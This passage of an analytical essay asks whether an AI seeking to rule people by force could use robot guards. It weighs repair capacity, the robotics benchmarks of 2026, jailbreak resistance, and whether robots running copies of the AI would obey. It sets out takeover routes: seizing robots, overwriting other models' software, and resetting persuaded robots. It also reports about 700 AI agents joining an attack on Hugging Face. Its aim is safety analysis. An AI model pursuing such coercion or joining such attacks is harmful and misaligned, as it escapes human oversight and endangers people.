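Whether this works depends on how much repair work each robot creates. The robot that breaks down weekly and needs 40 hours of repairs could work 84 hours a week if it spent half its time charging. A repair robot as fast as a human mechanic could maintain itself and about one other robot, so 1,000 robots on guard would need about 909 more to do all the repairs, including repairs to the repair robots. But if the robots took three times as long as people, each would create 120 hours of repair work a week and supply only 84, so no number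 of robots could keep up.

Cotra expects extensive use of general-purpose robotics to solve the problem. Engineers first automated narrow mental tasks such as arithmetic and chess, each with its own method, but AI later learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, through training on a broad range of material. She thinks physical work will follow a similar pattern, so that a robot could repair an unfamiliar machine by reading the manual, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

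By late 2026, some evidence supported her view. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. After five iterations, the results were very good. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that compares robot-control systems, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

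Lee replies to Cotra that companies may go on pairing people with specialised robots for a long time, because a simpler machine can usually do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, with a person doing the rest, such as carrying over a box of parts. This matters because the AI's robots would probably come from the companies that make them for ordinary customers. He also emphasises tacit knowledge, which people have but have never written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, he thinks it could take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra answers that companies can profit from training AI on this knowledge, so they have good reason to do it.

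In favour of a small robot force, Lee concedes that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with ones that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. He offers this as a reason to think that a civilisation of AIs would need far more than a thousand bodies, but a guard force might not.

Even robots that could repair one another would need spare parts. A new elbow motor contains copper and magnets, and somebody has to mine the metal and run the factory. If robots did the mining and manufacturing too, the AI would not need to make people work. Until then, it would still depend on people to supply the parts.

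### What robots could do by late 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's robots worked on a real production line. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's new robot-control model. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots made by Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. One AI model tracked the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands. The trial was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made or how long they worked.

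The people running a factory want its robots to succeed. Engineers can put the bins in convenient places, and nobody hides the brackets. People under guard would try to make the robots fail, so a robot's high score in a factory is weak evidence of how well it could control them.

Models score lower on more varied tests. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes and kept only its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

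The results differed greatly between tasks. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

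A coercive AI could benefit from this imbalance. Models have already mastered in simulation the skills needed to walk to a technician and stand nearby, but they lack the dexterity to repair a pump. Robots might therefore be able to guard people before they can do those people's jobs, which is when robot enforcers would matter. But an enforcer also has to deal with a technician who runs, hides or pushes it over, which is much harder than walking around packages.

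Real robots are improving quickly too. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), it succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot, which no AI had done in the test before, and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts. But if each step of a repair succeeded 41.2% of the time, a three-step repair would succeed only 7% of the time, so these robots could not yet replace the mechanics.

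Playground found a similar acceleration across five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in three months. But robots were still slow, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved. Slowness is a particular problem for the repair loop because slow robots may create more work than they can do.

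Some doubts about robot hands have weakened. Lee argued that picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, and that the human hand has many touch sensors to help. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist who expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence managed both using only vision, with more video demonstrations. A person still had to operate the robot by remote control hundreds of times to teach it each task. But once one robot has learned to insert a key, its maker can copy the skill to others.

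An AI that broke into a working robot might find a trained controller already inside, so it would not have to teach the robot to walk. This matters because Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a trained controller.

There would be too few robots for some time. Cotra's understanding was that companies were producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production annually, it would take four years to make the 143,000 robots needed to control a million workers in the example with *m* = 3. The AI would have to get nearly every robot, and none could wear out. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable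 robots.

### Would the robots obey?

Arendt's pushbutton works only if the robots do what the person pressing it wants. A robot with simple software might do so, but it would be a poor guard because it could not tell a technician fetching a spare part from one trying to escape. A robot that can tell the difference needs a capable AI model, which might also judge the order itself.

The coercer could run a copy of itself in every robot. The copies would start with the same goals, and none would want a salary or fear prison. This would not completely solve the loyalty problem, because copies face different situations and do different things. In a July 2026 incident, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The 700 might encourage an AI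 looking for enforcers. The others did not necessarily object, but a guard force in which four out of ten robots did something else would leave large gaps.

Copies also tend to share weaknesses. If ten human guards each have an independent 5% chance of refusing an order, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in ten trillion. If ten identical robots each have the same 5% chance but always decide alike in the same situation, the chance that all ten refuse is 5%. An argument that persuades one robot to let the technician go might work on every robot in the building. The AI could, however, correct the error in all of them at once. It could also restore a persuaded robot to a version from before it heard the argument, which a human tyrant cannot do with his guards.

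Workers could also try to trick the robots. Google DeepMind published a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round an AI's safety rules) along with its new robot model. 凤凰网科技 reports that one of the company's models, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. At 99.5%, if 100 workers each made one independent attempt a day, at least one would succeed on about 39% of days. But the test measured whether people could trick a robot into doing harm, and tricking it into ignoring an escape might be easier or harder.

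Some developers want their AI to be able to refuse orders of this kind. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) share Forethought's worry that AI could let people seize power illegitimately without human cooperation. So they ask Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a power grab requires. Just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things they tell Claude never to do.

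If this training works, it restores premise 4 for machines. A robot or a guard that might refuse an order cannot hold the chain together unless something else secures its obedience. The coercer could not frighten such a robot with prison or win it over with a bonus.

But Askell and colleagues warn that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to their ideals. Their document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The protection would be weakest if the coercer and the robots ran on the same model. An AI that had decided to rule people by force would already have departed from such principles, and its copies probably would have too.

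The protection would be stronger if the robots ran on another developer's model. They might refuse the AI's orders, and it would then have to replace their software with its own. If they accepted updates over a network, it could try to do this remotely. Otherwise, it would have to ask someone in the workshop to do it.
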